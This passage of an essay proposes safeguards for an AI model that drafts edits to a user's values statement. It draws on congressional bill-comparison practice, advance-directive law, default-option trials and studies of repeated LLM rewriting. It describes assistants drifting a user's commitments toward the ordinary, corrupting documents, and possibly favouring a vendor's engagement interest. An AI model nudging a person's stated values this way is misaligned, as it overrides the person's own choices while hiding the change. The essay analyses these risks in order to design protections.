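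The software warns users when it can't carry out an amendment because of a drafting error or a fault in the database or the software itself. It also warns them if someone has already made the change. A values statement needs this kind of check too. If the assistant drafts an edit on Monday and Ines rewrites the sentence on Tuesday, the software should reject Monday's edit and ask the assistant to start again.

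Moved text was hard to follow in an early version of the display. The Office of the Clerk's *Comparative Print Project* (2021) gives the example of a bill to protect wilderness in Colorado. One version of the bill listed 12 areas in 12 similar paragraphs. The next version dropped three areas, then reordered and renumbered the rest. It also cut two of the remaining areas by about a quarter, one of them from 19,839 acres to 14,886. The display correctly marked the differences, but readers could not easily tell which three areas had been dropped.

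The developers could have set the software to match paragraphs that were less alike, but then it might have matched unrelated paragraphs in other bills. Microsoft Word did worse with this bill. It marked the whole old version as deleted and the whole new version as added, which is technically correct but useless to anyone looking for the missing areas.

The Clerk's staff also worried that people would read only the marked changes. They added a tool for reading the whole bill because a bill's free-standing provisions matter as much as those that amend existing law. The Corregidor bill would have been a good example.

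By July 2026, according to the Office of the Clerk's *Comparative Print Suite* (2026), all House staff could compare versions of a bill. More than 400 who had completed an online course could also see how a bill would change current law. A Senate trial that began in 2025 had given access to more than 70 staff in Senate offices and 30 support staff. The Clerk reports recent refinements to the language processing but gives no error rates.

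The public can't use the Suite. The struck rule would have put each comparison on a public website. Under the current arrangement, the people who work on a change get the best view of it, while most people affected by a law will have to wait until it passes or rely on someone else's account. For a values statement, the person affected must get the full comparison and shouldn't need a course to understand it.

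### The record after a law passes

In March 2020 Congress amended a list in the tax code. The bill was written as instructions to delete an "and", replace a full stop with a comma and another "and", and add "(vii) any qualified improvement property." In the amended law, the list just has a seventh item. The change let shops and restaurants deduct the cost of refitting their premises much sooner.

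A reader of the amended list in the US Code can trace the seventh item to the law that added it. The House's Office of the Law Revision Counsel maintains the Code, which arranges the general and permanent federal laws by subject. After each section, the office's editors print a source credit that lists the law that created the section and every law that has amended it. Notes below the credit describe each amendment, including the 2020 law's addition of item (vii).

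The British website legislation.gov.uk, run by the National Archives, marks amendments in the text itself. Square brackets enclose words that a later Act inserted or substituted, and a numbered note identifies the Act and the date. For many laws, readers can also see the version in force on a chosen past date. If the editors have not yet incorporated an amendment, a notice at the top of the page lists it as outstanding.

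A past version of her statement would help Ines question something an agent had done. If an agent accepted a Sunday meeting on 14 June, she would need to see the statement as it stood that day, since the agent can't have followed a sentence she added in July. A notice of outstanding changes would also help, for example by showing her that the assistant's summary did not yet reflect the correction she made that morning.

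### When the convenient text is wrong

Congress passes individual Acts, which the government publishes in order in the Statutes at Large. The editors of the US Code then fit each Act's provisions into the existing arrangement and carry out its amendments. Most people read the Code because it is far easier to use, but it is often not the document Congress enacted. Somebody therefore has to decide which text counts if the two disagree.

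Under section 204 of title 1 of the US Code, about half of the Code's titles are only "prima facie" evidence of the law, which means that courts accept them until someone shows that the enacted text differs. The Supreme Court confirmed in 1943 that the Statutes at Large prevail when the two differ. Congress has enacted the remaining titles as law, so their text is itself the law.

The difference mattered in a 1993 Supreme Court case about banks. In 1916 Congress had allowed national banks in towns of up to 5,000 people to sell insurance. The Code's editors dropped the provision in 1952, stating that Congress had repealed it in 1918. The Court unanimously held that Congress had never repealed it. Misplaced quotation marks in the 1916 Act had made the provision look like part of a section that Congress replaced in 1918. The provision had therefore been missing from the Code for about forty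 years while still in force.

Ines's own sentences should be authoritative, like the Statutes at Large, and the assistant's summary should be treated as an editor's arrangement of them. The software would mark the summary as derived and link each line to the sentences it came from. If the assistant described her as flexible about work, but she had written that she keeps Sundays for her family, an agent would have to follow what she wrote.

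She should still be able to adopt the assistant's wording, as Congress does when it enacts a title of the Code. A machine may describe her better than she can, as some participants in the study by Yun and colleagues found. But she would have to read the full text and then adopt it by a separate decision. The assistant's summary would not become her own statement of her values just by staying on a settings page, even if everyone forgot that it was a summary.

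The bank case also shows that such a rule protects Ines only if people or agents consult the authoritative text. Lawyers use the Code because it is convenient, and agents will prefer a short summary to years of Ines's sentences for the same reason. An agent could use the summary for restaurant bookings, but it should read her own words before it accepts work on a Sunday.

### Readings, single subjects and expiry dates

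Legislatures also control the order in which members approve a change. In the British House of Commons, a bill's first reading is a formality. At second reading, members debate whether they want the bill at all. A committee then goes through the wording, and the whole House considers the bill again at report stage and third reading before it goes to the House of Lords.

This order separates the principle of a change from its wording, while a single "accept" button combines them. The assistant could first ask Ines, "Has your rule about Sundays changed?" and draft a new sentence only if she said yes. As in the order of steps that Yun and colleagues propose, she would answer before seeing any draft.

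More than 40 state constitutions in the US limit most bills to a single subject, partly to stop legislators from attaching an unpopular measure to a popular one. Courts often struggle to decide what counts as one subject, since "taxation" can cover almost anything. In a person's stated values, "family" is just as broad, which is another reason to limit each proposed edit to a single commitment rather than a single topic.

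Some laws include a sunset clause, which ends a provision on a set date unless the legislature renews it. The federal ban on certain assault weapons expired this way in 2004. Congress also set an expiry date for some of the surveillance powers it had granted after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and specified that parts of the surveillance law would then return to their wording on 25 October 2001, the day before the powers took effect. Congress renewed the powers several times before they lapsed in March 2020.

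That design would suit a remark like "I have to be flexible this quarter". The assistant could propose an exception to the Sunday rule until 30 June, after which Ines's old sentence would return automatically. The repeated renewals suggest a risk, though. If the software asks her every three months whether to extend the exception, she may do so out of habit.

An expiry date on the original commitment would be a mistake. A sunset clause ends a provision unless the legislature renews it, but Ines may say nothing about a commitment for years because she has no trouble keeping it.

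After many amendments, a legislature may restate a whole area of law. The British Parliament does this with consolidation Acts, which bring scattered provisions together and are supposed to leave their substance largely unchanged. A person could restate her values every few years for the same reason, and use the new document as a baseline for later comparisons. But a commitment can easily be lost in a restatement, so the software should list everything in the old version that has no counterpart in the new one.

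### Unread bills and missing lines

None of these procedures guarantees that anyone reads the text. One bill that the Clerk used to demonstrate the software began as the "United States–Mexico Economic Partnership Act" and ended as the "Consolidated Appropriations Act of 2021". The final version was 5,593 pages long, and both chambers passed it within a day of its release. Even if members had read for 72 hours without sleeping, they would have had about 46 seconds per page.

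Members don't all need to read every page, because staff and committees negotiate the parts they know best. Much of a bill like this also comes from earlier bills that some members have already studied. But a vote for the whole package is very weak evidence that a member agreed with any one page. If Ines clicks "accept all", that is also very weak evidence that she agreed with any one edit, and she has no staff to review the edits for her.

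Approval of one text can also be applied to another. While preparing a budget bill for the House in early 2006, a Senate clerk wrote that Medicare would pay to rent certain medical equipment for 36 months, instead of the 13 the Senate had voted for. The House passed the version with 36, staff changed it back to 13, and the president signed a text that the House had never voted on. Courts let the law stand because the presiding officers of both chambers had certified it.

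Software can prevent this mistake fairly easily. When Ines accepts an edit, the software can store an identifier calculated from the exact words on her screen, as Git does for a commit. If another process later tidies the sentence, the identifier will no longer match, and the software can treat the new wording as a new proposal.

Congress added the seventh item to the tax list to fix another kind of mistake, an omission. A 2017 tax law had merged several categories of building improvements into one. Its drafters meant to let businesses write off these improvements over 15 years, but forgot to put the new category on the 15-year list. Businesses had to use 39 years instead, and missed out on an immediate deduction, until Congress added the category more than two years later. The correction applied as if it had been in the 2017 law from the start.

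A comparison with existing law would have shown every word that the 2017 bill removed or added, but it could not have marked a line that was missing from the bill. To find the omission, someone would have had to compare how the old and new laws treated a shop's new floor. Testing an edit on sample invitations could reveal a similar gap in Ines's statement.

These failures are well known because they were unusual or expensive, so they don't show how often the procedures fail. No one seems to have measured how many mistakes the Ramseyer rule has prevented, either. The case for it is mostly that, for nearly a century, members who wanted to understand a bill kept asking for better comparisons.

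### Opponents with a reason to read

The Ramseyer rule works partly because some members want bills to fail. Wolcott was a Republican in a House with a large Democratic majority when he sent the education bill back to its committee. In 1966 John Bell Williams of Mississippi, a segregationist, used the rule to challenge that year's civil rights bill, arguing that the committee's report did not properly show the changes to existing law. He probably cared more about stopping the bill than about how the report showed the changes, but a committee that expects such objections has a good reason to prepare its comparison carefully.

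Outsiders read laws closely for similar reasons. The dispute over the missing bank provision reached the Supreme Court because insurance agents, who didn't want banks as competitors, had sued. But neither side questioned whether the provision still existed until the appeals court raised the issue.

Nobody opposes the assistant's edit to Ines's statement. The assistant's designers built it to make proposals useful enough to accept, and Ines would like to finish the review. A second model could argue for the old sentence, or at least list what the new wording no longer protects, as opposition staff do with legislative amendments, but unlike a political opponent, it would lose nothing if the edit went through.

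How Ines spends her Sundays also affects her husband and children. She could set the software to notify her husband whenever someone proposes a change to her rule about Sundays, and to wait a few days for his comments before asking for her decision. She may not want him to read everything else she has written about herself, so the software should let her share one commitment at a time.

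## Advance directives: default wording, witnesses and the right to revoke

An advance directive sets out the medical care someone would want if they could no longer decide for themselves. It is the closest established equivalent to Ines's values statement. Like hers, it describes what one person cares about, and strangers may have to act on it. California passed the first US law on advance directives in 1976, so legislators have had fifty years to settle who may witness one, how its author can cancel it, and what to do when the author seems to have changed.

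### Parts, witnesses and revocation

Utah's *Uniform Health Care Decisions Act* defines an advance directive as a power of attorney for health care, a health care instruction, or both. The power of attorney names an agent, often a spouse or adult child, to make decisions for the person. The instruction records the person's wishes, such as refusing a feeding tube if they are permanently unconscious. Delaware has a similar law, and Cape Gazette's *Five Things to Know About the New Law* (2025) explains that the agent's authority begins only when the patient lacks capacity (the ability to make the decision). Until then, doctors ask the patient, whereas software acts on Ines's statement while she is well and could answer a question.

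Both states drew on a model act approved in 2023 by the Uniform Law Commission, which drafts laws for US states to adopt. Under the model act, a power of attorney needs the person's signature and one adult witness, who must reasonably believe that the person is acting voluntarily and knowingly. The witness can't be the agent, the agent's spouse or, if the person lives in a nursing home, a member of its staff. An instruction is less formal, and something a patient tells a doctor can count as one.

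Revoking a directive is easier than making one. Under the model act, a person with capacity can revoke a directive by any act that clearly shows they intend to, including telling a health professional. A newer directive also replaces an older one wherever the two conflict. Similarly, English law requires a refusal of life-sustaining treatment to be written, signed and witnessed, but allows the person to withdraw it aloud.

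Easy revocation suits medicine because a patient who cancels a refusal usually gets treated and can still reconsider. Dropping Ines's Sunday rule isn't similarly safe, because the day then goes to whoever asks for it first. The equivalent for her would be an easy way to cancel the assistant's edits. She should be able to restore her own words with one sentence, and replacing them should require more than that.

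The model act makes one exception to easy revocation. According to the Hawaii House of Representatives, it lets people include a "Ulysses clause" in a directive about mental health care, named after the Greek hero whose crew tied him to the mast so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. Someone with recurring psychosis can describe an episode in advance and give up the right to revoke the directive while the episode lasts. Because giving up that right is serious, the act requires two witnesses to attest that the person understood the clause. Ines could arrange a mild version of this by telling her software not to accept any loosening of the Sunday rule between Friday evening and Monday morning.

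### When the author seems to have changed

In 2003 the High Court in London had to decide whether a young woman's conduct had revoked her advance directive. Raised in a Muslim family, she had become a Jehovah's Witness and signed a directive refusing blood transfusions. Under its terms, she could revoke it only in writing. Two years later she was gravely ill and could not communicate. Her father told the court that, since signing it, she had become engaged to a Muslim man, promised to return to Islam, and stopped going to Jehovah's Witness meetings. The judge held that people cannot bind themselves to revoke a directive only in writing, and that the evidence left too much doubt about her refusal for doctors to follow it. England's Mental Capacity Act now invalidates an advance refusal if the person who made it has since done anything "clearly inconsistent" with it.

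That rule partly supports an assistant that infers a change from behaviour. But the woman had apparently abandoned the faith her refusal depended on, while Ines has worked on some Sundays, and people who believe in a rule sometimes break it. The judge also had to guess, because the patient couldn't answer and a mistake might have killed her, whereas Ines's assistant has time to ask Ines.

Conflicts are harder to resolve when the person has dementia. Toomey's *Advance medical decision-making differs* describes the usual presumption that a preference someone expressed with capacity should prevail over a contrary one they express after serious cognitive decline. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin defended this view in 1993 with the case of Margo, a cheerful woman with dementia who enjoyed peanut butter and jelly sandwiches and painted much the same picture every day. Dworkin thought that if Margo,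 before developing dementia, had refused life-saving treatment should she ever have it, doctors should respect her refusal because she had judged what would suit her life as a whole. Rebecca Dresser, a legal scholar, objected that the earlier Margo might have misjudged what life with dementia would be like, and that the present Margo has interests of her own.

Ines has not lost capacity, so this argument does not allow her assistant to overrule her. If she says on a Sunday night that she will take the call, the software should let her, but it need not change her values statement. A competent patient can accept a treatment that her directive refuses without rewriting the directive. A values statement likewise needs to let her make an exception without changing the rule.

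### Forms with an answer already selected

The form itself can influence what people put in a directive. Halpern, Loewenstein and colleagues (2013), in *Default Options In Advance Directives Influence How Patients Set Goals*, randomly assigned legally valid forms to 132 outpatients with incurable lung and other chest diseases. One version had comfort-oriented care already marked with an X, another had life-extending care marked, and a third had nothing marked. Patients could override the default by crossing it out and initialling another option. They had learned from a nurse and the written consent form that their version would be assigned at random and that they could choose any option on it.

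In *Effect of default options in advance directives on hospital-free days*, Halpern, Small and colleagues (2020) report a later, larger trial that randomised 515 seriously ill patients, most of them with cancer, at 20 clinics in Pennsylvania. The table gives the share of patients who chose comfort as their overall goal.

| | Comfort pre-selected | Nothing pre-selected | Life extension pre-selected |
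|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, 94 completed directives | 77% | 61% | 43% |
| Larger trial, 264 completed directives | 63.5% | 49.5% | 37.5% |
| Larger trial, all 492 eligible patients | 33.9% | 28.5% | 22.0% |

The last row counts everyone who did not return a valid form as not having chosen comfort. This lowers the percentages but accounts for the possibility that the forms affected who returned them. The order stays the same.

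In the first trial, 43% of patients whose form pre-selected life extension crossed it out and chose comfort. A comparison with the blank form suggests that 30% to 40% of the patients who would otherwise have chosen differently kept the default. *Structuring healthcare advance directives* found the same pattern among Chinese patients with advanced cancer, though far fewer of them wanted comfort care to begin with. In that study, 32.6% chose comfort when the form pre-selected it, versus 16.3% on a comparable form that didn't.

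After patients in the first trial returned their forms, a researcher called them, explained the manipulation, read their choices back and asked if they wanted to change anything. Of the 95 patients, 2 reconsidered. One sent in a new directive that changed only his agent, and the other never returned a new form, so nobody changed a decision about care.

Halpern and colleagues conclude that patients may not have deep-seated preferences about such care. The phone call is weaker evidence for this than the randomised comparison, because changing an answer took work. Pennsylvania required two witnesses or a notary, so a patient with lung disease who had second thoughts would have had to arrange the signing again. This requirement protected the document, but it also made the effect of the pre-marked X harder to undo.

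In the larger trial, the forms changed what patients wrote, but over a median of 18 months the three groups did not differ in quality of life, place of death, admissions or hospital costs. Neither default reduced the days patients spent out of hospital. Perhaps few doctors consulted the forms, or they asked the patients directly. This offers Ines little reassurance, because software may consult her statement every time someone sends her an invitation.

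### Warning people about the default

*Warning* (Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues, 2015) tested whether telling people about a default removes its effect. Highly educated volunteers, about 50 years old on average, completed a hypothetical directive online with the answers already selected. Some learned about the defaults beforehand and the rest afterwards. Everyone then filled in a second form with nothing selected. The figures show how often people chose comfort over a life-prolonging treatment, averaged across five treatments such as dialysis and a ventilator.

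| What people knew when they answered | Comfort pre-selected | Life extension pre-selected | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the defaults | 46.9% | 30.2% | 16.7 points |
| Told beforehand | 50.7% | 41.2% | 9.5 points |
| Told afterwards, answering again on a blank form | 47.3% | 36.3% | 11.0 points |

The last row is the most worrying for a values statement. These people knew that their default was random and that others had received the opposite one, so they had no reason to read it as advice. They gave their second answer on a blank form, so keeping the old answer saved them no effort. Most of the gap remained anyway, apparently because their first answers influenced their second. If Ines accepts the assistant's sentence and the software later invites her to start again, her new answer may still lean towards the draft, so a blank page is more useful before she sees the draft than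 after.

The defaults had no detectable effect on the volunteers' overall goal. More than three-quarters chose comfort whichever form they received. Patients in both trials of real directives were less settled, possibly because they were less educated on average or because the question was not hypothetical for them. Still, the volunteers' answers fit the view that wording affects how people apply a value more than the value itself.

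### How long care preferences last

A directive that accurately records a patient's wishes may no longer match them a year later. *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) reviewed 25 studies of 5,711 patients. In 10 of the studies, more than half the patients changed their goals or preferences at least once. Goals and preferences tended to shift when patients' health, mood or understanding of their illness changed. Planning ahead did not reliably make preferences more stable.

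The more often researchers ask, though, the more likely a patient is to change an answer "at least once". Suppose every patient has a fixed preference between two options but gives the wrong answer one time in ten, because of tiredness or a misread question. If researchers asked twice, 18% of patients would appear to have changed. If they asked seven times, the most in any of these studies, 52% would. That is a rise of about 7 percentage points per extra question, the same rise Murali and colleagues found across the better studies. Error can't be the whole explanation, since it wouldn't follow hospital stays or depression, but it could account for a good part of the instability.

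An assistant that reads Ines's chats every day is in effect asking her far more than seven times. It will keep finding apparent changes of mind, and if it proposes an edit for each one, some will reach her on a day when she happens to agree. It should wait until a change has lasted through several different circumstances, including weeks without a deadline.

Broad priorities seem more stable than the wish to live longer. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* followed frail older people for 24 weeks and asked them to rate six priorities. At least 80% gave stable ratings to comfort, independence, quality of life, support for those close to them and staying out of hospital, but only 61% did so for extending life. However, broad priorities are also easier to agree with each time someone is asked, and they give a doctor less guidance on whether to use a ventilator. A statement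 could include both a specific instruction and the priority behind it, so that a reader can see when the instruction no longer serves that priority.

### What signatures and witnesses are for

In 1941 two American law articles set out reasons for formalities that lawyers still use. Ashbel Gulliver and Catherine Tilson wrote about wills and gifts, and Lon Fuller about contracts.

All three authors saw formalities as a source of proof. A signed paper is better evidence than a relative's memory, especially once the person who signed it has died. Formalities also encourage caution, which Gulliver and Tilson called the ritual function. People talk carelessly about who will get the house, and a signing ceremony makes them realise that this time it counts. Fuller added the channelling function, which is to provide a recognised form. He borrowed a comparison with coins, whose stamp saves everyone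 from weighing the metal. Similarly, a judge who sees a properly signed will doesn't have to work out whether it was a draft.

Gulliver and Tilson discussed one more purpose, protecting the person from pressure by requiring witnesses with nothing to gain. They doubted this was still worth much, since most people no longer made their wills on their deathbeds.

An "accept" button works as proof if the software saves the exact text and the time. It can also be a recognised form if "accepted" always means the same thing. But it does almost nothing to make people careful, judging by Claude Code's permission prompts. For a change to a commitment, the software could require Ines to do something she does nowhere else, such as typing out the new sentence. Many US states accept a will without witnesses if the person wrote it by hand, partly because that is hard to do absent-mindedly. Copying "I try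 to protect family time" might make her notice the "try". It might also make the assistant's words feel more like her own, so the record should still show who drafted them.

In *Intuitive vs Deliberative Approaches to Making Decisions About Life Support*, hospital patients encouraged to deliberate made much the same choices as patients who had to answer on instinct. A signing ceremony may therefore do little to improve the judgement of someone who has read the text, though it may catch someone who hasn't.

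Witnesses are harder to find. A witness to a directive vouches that the person signed freely and doesn't have to judge whether the wishes are wise, so anyone without a stake could witness for Ines. Her husband has a stake because he gets her company on Sundays, and her manager has one too, so neither would make a good witness.

### When the drafter stands to gain

English courts have held since 1838 that they should be suspicious when someone who prepares a will also receives something under it. In a 1958 House of Lords case, a solicitor named Nye had drafted a complicated will for an elderly client that left him whatever remained after her other gifts. He lost that share. Under the Lords' ruling, a drafter in Nye's position can still benefit, but must show that the client really understood and approved the gift.

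English law treats this separately from undue influence, which it reserves for pressure strong enough to overpower someone's will. Courts in many US states connect the two by presuming undue influence if a beneficiary whom the dead person trusted also helped to arrange the will. The beneficiary must then rebut that presumption. California goes further and conclusively presumes undue influence against a drafter who benefits, with exceptions for family members, among others. The gift can also survive if an independent lawyer first counselled the person making it without the beneficiary present.

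The company that makes Ines's assistant may gain from the Sunday edit, even though the assistant itself inherits nothing. Her rule against Sunday work keeps her away from a work tool one day a week, and people who use a product daily are less likely to cancel it. The company could therefore benefit even if her extra hours cost it money under a flat subscription. If her employer pays for the assistant, the employer gains more directly. A company that trains its assistant to keep users active could, without planning to, end up with one that finds reasons for them to be flexible.

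The gain from any one edit is tiny compared with a legacy to the solicitor who drafted the will, and a court would hardly bother with it. Across millions of users the total could be large, and no single user would see the pattern. The rule about drafters applies fairly well here: when an edit would increase use of the assistant or benefit whoever pays for it, a click should not be enough to accept it. The software should state that interest beside the proposal and keep the old sentence until Ines has described the change in her own words. An edit that goes against the company's interest, such as a new rule about closing the laptop at six, deserves less suspicion.

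Disclosure alone would probably achieve little, since the defaults remained effective even after people were warned about them. Independent advice is more promising but hard to get from machines. A second company would not profit from Ines using the first company's assistant, but it would still benefit from people consulting assistants in general. An adviser that a charity runs, or a friend, would come closer to California's independent lawyer.

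### Predicting a patient's wishes

Most patients who lose capacity have left no directive, and relatives guess their wishes wrong about a third of the time. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposes a language model trained further on one person's emails, medical records, questionnaire answers and perhaps browsing history. Doctors and family could ask this "digital psychological twin" which treatment the patient would choose and how much say the patient would want the family to have. Ideally the patient would give permission beforehand and could exclude material, such as old social media posts that no longer reflect them.

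Nobody had completed such a model by April 2026, though Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) say in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* that they are working on one. In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, Starke, Schopp and colleagues (2025) built three simpler predictors from survey data on 1,811 people in Switzerland. The best predicted whether someone would want resuscitation with 70.6% accuracy, and all three did better than the person's partner. That accuracy is less impressive the more people agree. For example, if 65% wanted resuscitation, always predicting "yes" would be 65% accurate.

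Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that the personalised predictor faces a dilemma. If the patient's files contain a clear statement about the treatment, the family can read it, whereas a model trained on it loses the date, the listener and whether it was a joke. If the files contain nothing relevant, the model will still produce an answer in the patient's style, based on what people in general say. Marchegiani proposes instead that software search the files and show the family the patient's own words, with date, context and source, sorted into those for and against the treatment.

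This is the better design for a values statement because, unlike a prediction, it preserves provenance. The dilemma is a little too simple, though, because many files will contain individually inconclusive hints that add up, and a model might weigh a thousand of them better than a tired family could. Retrieval can also mislead by returning one-sided evidence. A search of Ines's chats would return twelve working Sundays under "for" and very little under "against", because she never wrote to her assistant when she was at the park.

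Funer and Hempeler (2026), in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, raise an objection that better accuracy would not resolve. Following the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, they hold that a directive is itself a choice, by which the person authorises others to act, as well as evidence of what that person would choose. Even a perfect prediction that Ines would agree to the Sunday edit would not be her agreement. Funer and Hempeler would rather use AI to help people write directives, and they accept that a predictor could contribute by offering guesses for the person to accept or change.

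Several proposals now combine advance directives with predictors. *Beyond presumed autonomy* (Diaz Milian and Bhattacharyya, 2025) describes a living will that a person writes with a predictor's help, after consenting to its use, and then validates. Earp and colleagues welcome the related idea of a predictor that "auto-fills" a directive for the person to approve or edit, and expect that more people would then complete one.

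They may be right about that, but an auto-filled directive is also a form with the answers already selected. Suppose the predictor is wrong about 30 people in 100. If those 30 behave like the patients in the first default trial, between 9 and 12 of them will sign the prediction anyway. A fluent draft that cites the person's own emails would probably be more persuasive than a printed X. Some of those signers may have had no firm preference for the predictor to get wrong. For the others, signing would record the machine's error as their own choice, which doctors rank above anything the family remembers.

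*Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2025) reports an early test in which 15 people aged 40 and over each trained an AI proxy and then faced five scenarios about resuscitation. The proxy and its owner agreed 86.7% of the time. The sample is tiny, and an owner's agreement with a persuasive proxy is weaker evidence than a proxy's agreement with an answer the owner wrote down first. Participants imagined that the proxy could make decisions subject to a human's sign-off, among other roles, but this would bring back the problem of getting that human to read what they were approving.

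The order that Yun and colleagues propose would be safer here too. The person would fill in a blank form before seeing any predictions, and the predictor would then flag only the answers that differed from its own. It could use its record of the person's earlier statements to show a note such as, "You refused a ventilator here, but in March you told your sister you'd want to try one for a week."

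### The price of formality

About one in three American adults has completed an advance directive, according to a 2017 review that Funer and Hempeler cite. Even people who intend to complete one often don't. In the larger default trial, every patient was seriously ill and had agreed to fill in a directive, but only 54% returned a valid one. In the first trial, more than a quarter of patients didn't finish, even though a nurse telephoned up to three times and offered an appointment to help.

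People who do complete an advance directive seldom revisit it. Sim and colleagues cite research showing that many people don't know they can update their documents, and that clinicians often can't access forms completed elsewhere. Official forms also become outdated. Hawaii's *Testimony of the Department of the Attorney General* (2025) argues that the sample forms in the state's statute follow the 1993 model act and create needless barriers. It proposes that the health department maintain the forms instead, so that the department can revise them promptly.

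When a patient has left no instructions, hospitals generally treat them, and relatives guess at the rest. Similarly, if Ines's software required a witness and a week's wait for every line of her statement, she would soon stop maintaining it. Agents would then rely on whatever they could infer from her chats, which would give the machine more influence than too little formality would.

Lawmakers have responded by keeping the purposes of formalities and relaxing the details. Since 1990 the Uniform Probate Code, a model law on wills, has let courts accept an improperly signed will if there is clear and convincing evidence that the person meant it as a will. Software could apply a similarly relaxed standard to Ines's own words. If she types "Sundays are for the kids again" into a chat, that should count at once because she wrote it herself. Formal steps should be reserved for machine-drafted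 edits that loosen a commitment.

The model act on health care has one provision for outdated documents that works even if nobody remembers to update them. If a married person has named their spouse as agent and either of them files for divorce, the appointment normally ends. The provision makes no assumption about whom the patient would want instead. Ines could attach similar events to her Sunday rule, such as a new job or her youngest child leaving home. When one occurred, the assistant would ask her whether the rule still held.

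## Repeated machine rewriting: how small accepted edits add up

Someone might revise an advance directive twice in ten years, but an assistant could propose an edit to Ines's values statement every week, giving drift far more chances to accumulate. No study seems to have followed a real values statement through years of edits, but researchers have made language models rewrite other texts many times and measured what remained of the original.

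### Telephone games

In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) adapted the children's game in which players whisper a message along a line and compare the last version with the first. They had language models rewrite each of 20 human-written texts 50 times in a row, and repeated every chain five times with each of six models. Depending on the task, the model had to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, take inspiration from it, or continue it.

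Texts that started far apart in rudeness, positivity, difficulty or length tended to move towards a common value, called an attractor. Rude texts soon became polite, for example. This tendency was weakest for rephrasing, the task most like editing a values statement. But the effect of one rewrite was a poor predictor of the effect of fifty. A text's reading difficulty could stay about the same after the first rewrite, then change greatly over the rest of the chain.

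*LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng and colleagues, 2025) measured changes in facts rather than tone. Models translated short English documents into another language and back 100 times. In the original version of one news story, a lorry driver was fined because his load had fallen onto a passing car. After ten translations into Thai and back, the story had a bus paying the fine, and after fifty, the bus was receiving compensation.

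Most of these losses were gradual, but their speed varied. With the same model and the same news stories, Thai chains lost facts about four times as fast as French ones. In chains that passed through four languages each round, only about 5% of the claims still matched the original after ten rounds. Stricter instructions and less random model output both reduced the losses. With almost no randomness, accuracy in the French chains fell for two rounds and then held steady.

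Most of the models in the two studies were small, and all are now old, so their error rates are weak evidence about today's assistants. The steady French chains still show that a cautious model can settle on a wording and keep it when nothing new comes in. But an assistant that reads Ines's chats gets a new reason every week to change her statement.

### Losses that came all at once

*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a much more abrupt loss. An AI agent kept a working document of lessons for doing tasks in simulated apps, and a model rewrote the whole document after each task. By step 60 the document had grown to 18,282 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite cut the document to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent reached with no document.

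This is a single case, chosen because it was striking. To prevent it, the researchers kept the lessons as separate numbered items, had the model propose small additions or changes, and used ordinary software to merge them. Because the model never rewrites the whole document, it can't wipe it out in one step.

Sudden failures also dominate the largest test of repeated editing. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested 19 models on editing real documents from 52 fields, including accounts, recipes and music notation. Each edit was paired with a second that should restore the original exactly. For example, a model might split a ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merge them back in date order. After ten round trips, or 20 edits, the three best models had lost about 25% of the content on average.

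About 80% of the damage behind that average came from a few round trips that each lowered the score by at least ten points out of 100, rather than from slow decay. Between 38% and 55% of runs had at least one such failure, depending on which of the three models was editing. The best models seldom deleted material and mostly introduced errors into it instead, which are harder for a reader to spot than a gap.

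Newer models have since replaced the best of the 19, and progress had been fast even among those. Two OpenAI models released 16 months apart scored 14.7% and 71.5%. A values statement is also short, and the newer of those two models kept 91% of the content in documents of about 1,000 tokens, compared with 60% at 10,000 tokens. If an assistant wrecked Ines's page in one edit, she would probably notice if she looked at the diff. Slow changes are a bigger problem for her because no single diff would look alarming.

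*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) separates the effect of rewriting from the effect of bad evidence. GPT-5.4 had solved 19 visual puzzles without notes. It then wrote notes from the correct solutions. When it wrote them from all the solutions together, it still solved every puzzle, even after refreshing the notes 50 times. But when it revised the notes after each puzzle, its success rate had dropped to about 53% by the tenth round. Both methods used the same solutions, so the repeated revision must have caused the drop.

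Although puzzle notes aren't values, the comparison suggests that the assistant should draft each new summary of Ines from her original sentences, not from its own last summary. In *HabitusMem*, Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026) built a memory system that works much this way. It goes back to the raw history each time and marks every claim as active, superseded or retracted. They argue that overwriting an old entry hides whether a person changed their preference or only asked the assistant to stop using it.

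### Towards the ordinary

If rewriting errors pointed in all directions, many would cancel out. Several experiments suggest that they often point the same way.

Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First-Class Objects*, planted 20 unusual instructions in a long conversation about a software project, such as retrying a failed request seven times instead of the usual three. They then had a model summarise the conversation repeatedly, as software does when a conversation outgrows the space available. On average, 91% of the instructions survived the first round, 62% the second and 46% the third. Wherever an instruction had been lost, the model confidently followed common practice instead.

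Zahn and Chana were promoting a rival way to store facts, so they had an interest in showing that summaries fail. Still, their instructions closely resemble Ines's rule. Most people who write about work and family say they want some balance between the two. "Whatever the work" is the unusual part of her sentence, so a summary is most likely to omit it. An agent without that phrase would treat her like everyone else, with no visible sign of an error.

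In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had three models revise 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, using the same expert feedback the students had received. The students' own revisions were small and varied in direction. The models made larger changes, mostly in the same direction, even when told to edit as little as possible. For example, one student had concluded that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars, and a model asked only to fix the grammar added "until we can implement them efficiently to truly reap their advantages".

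The researchers measured the direction of the shift by converting each essay into numbers that represent its meaning. These numbers also reflect style, so part of the shift may be a change in tone. But in a separate trial with 100 people, essays by those who relied heavily on a chatbot were nearly 70% more likely to stay neutral on the question asked. In a statement of values, a shift towards neutrality would replace a rule about Sundays with a remark about balance.

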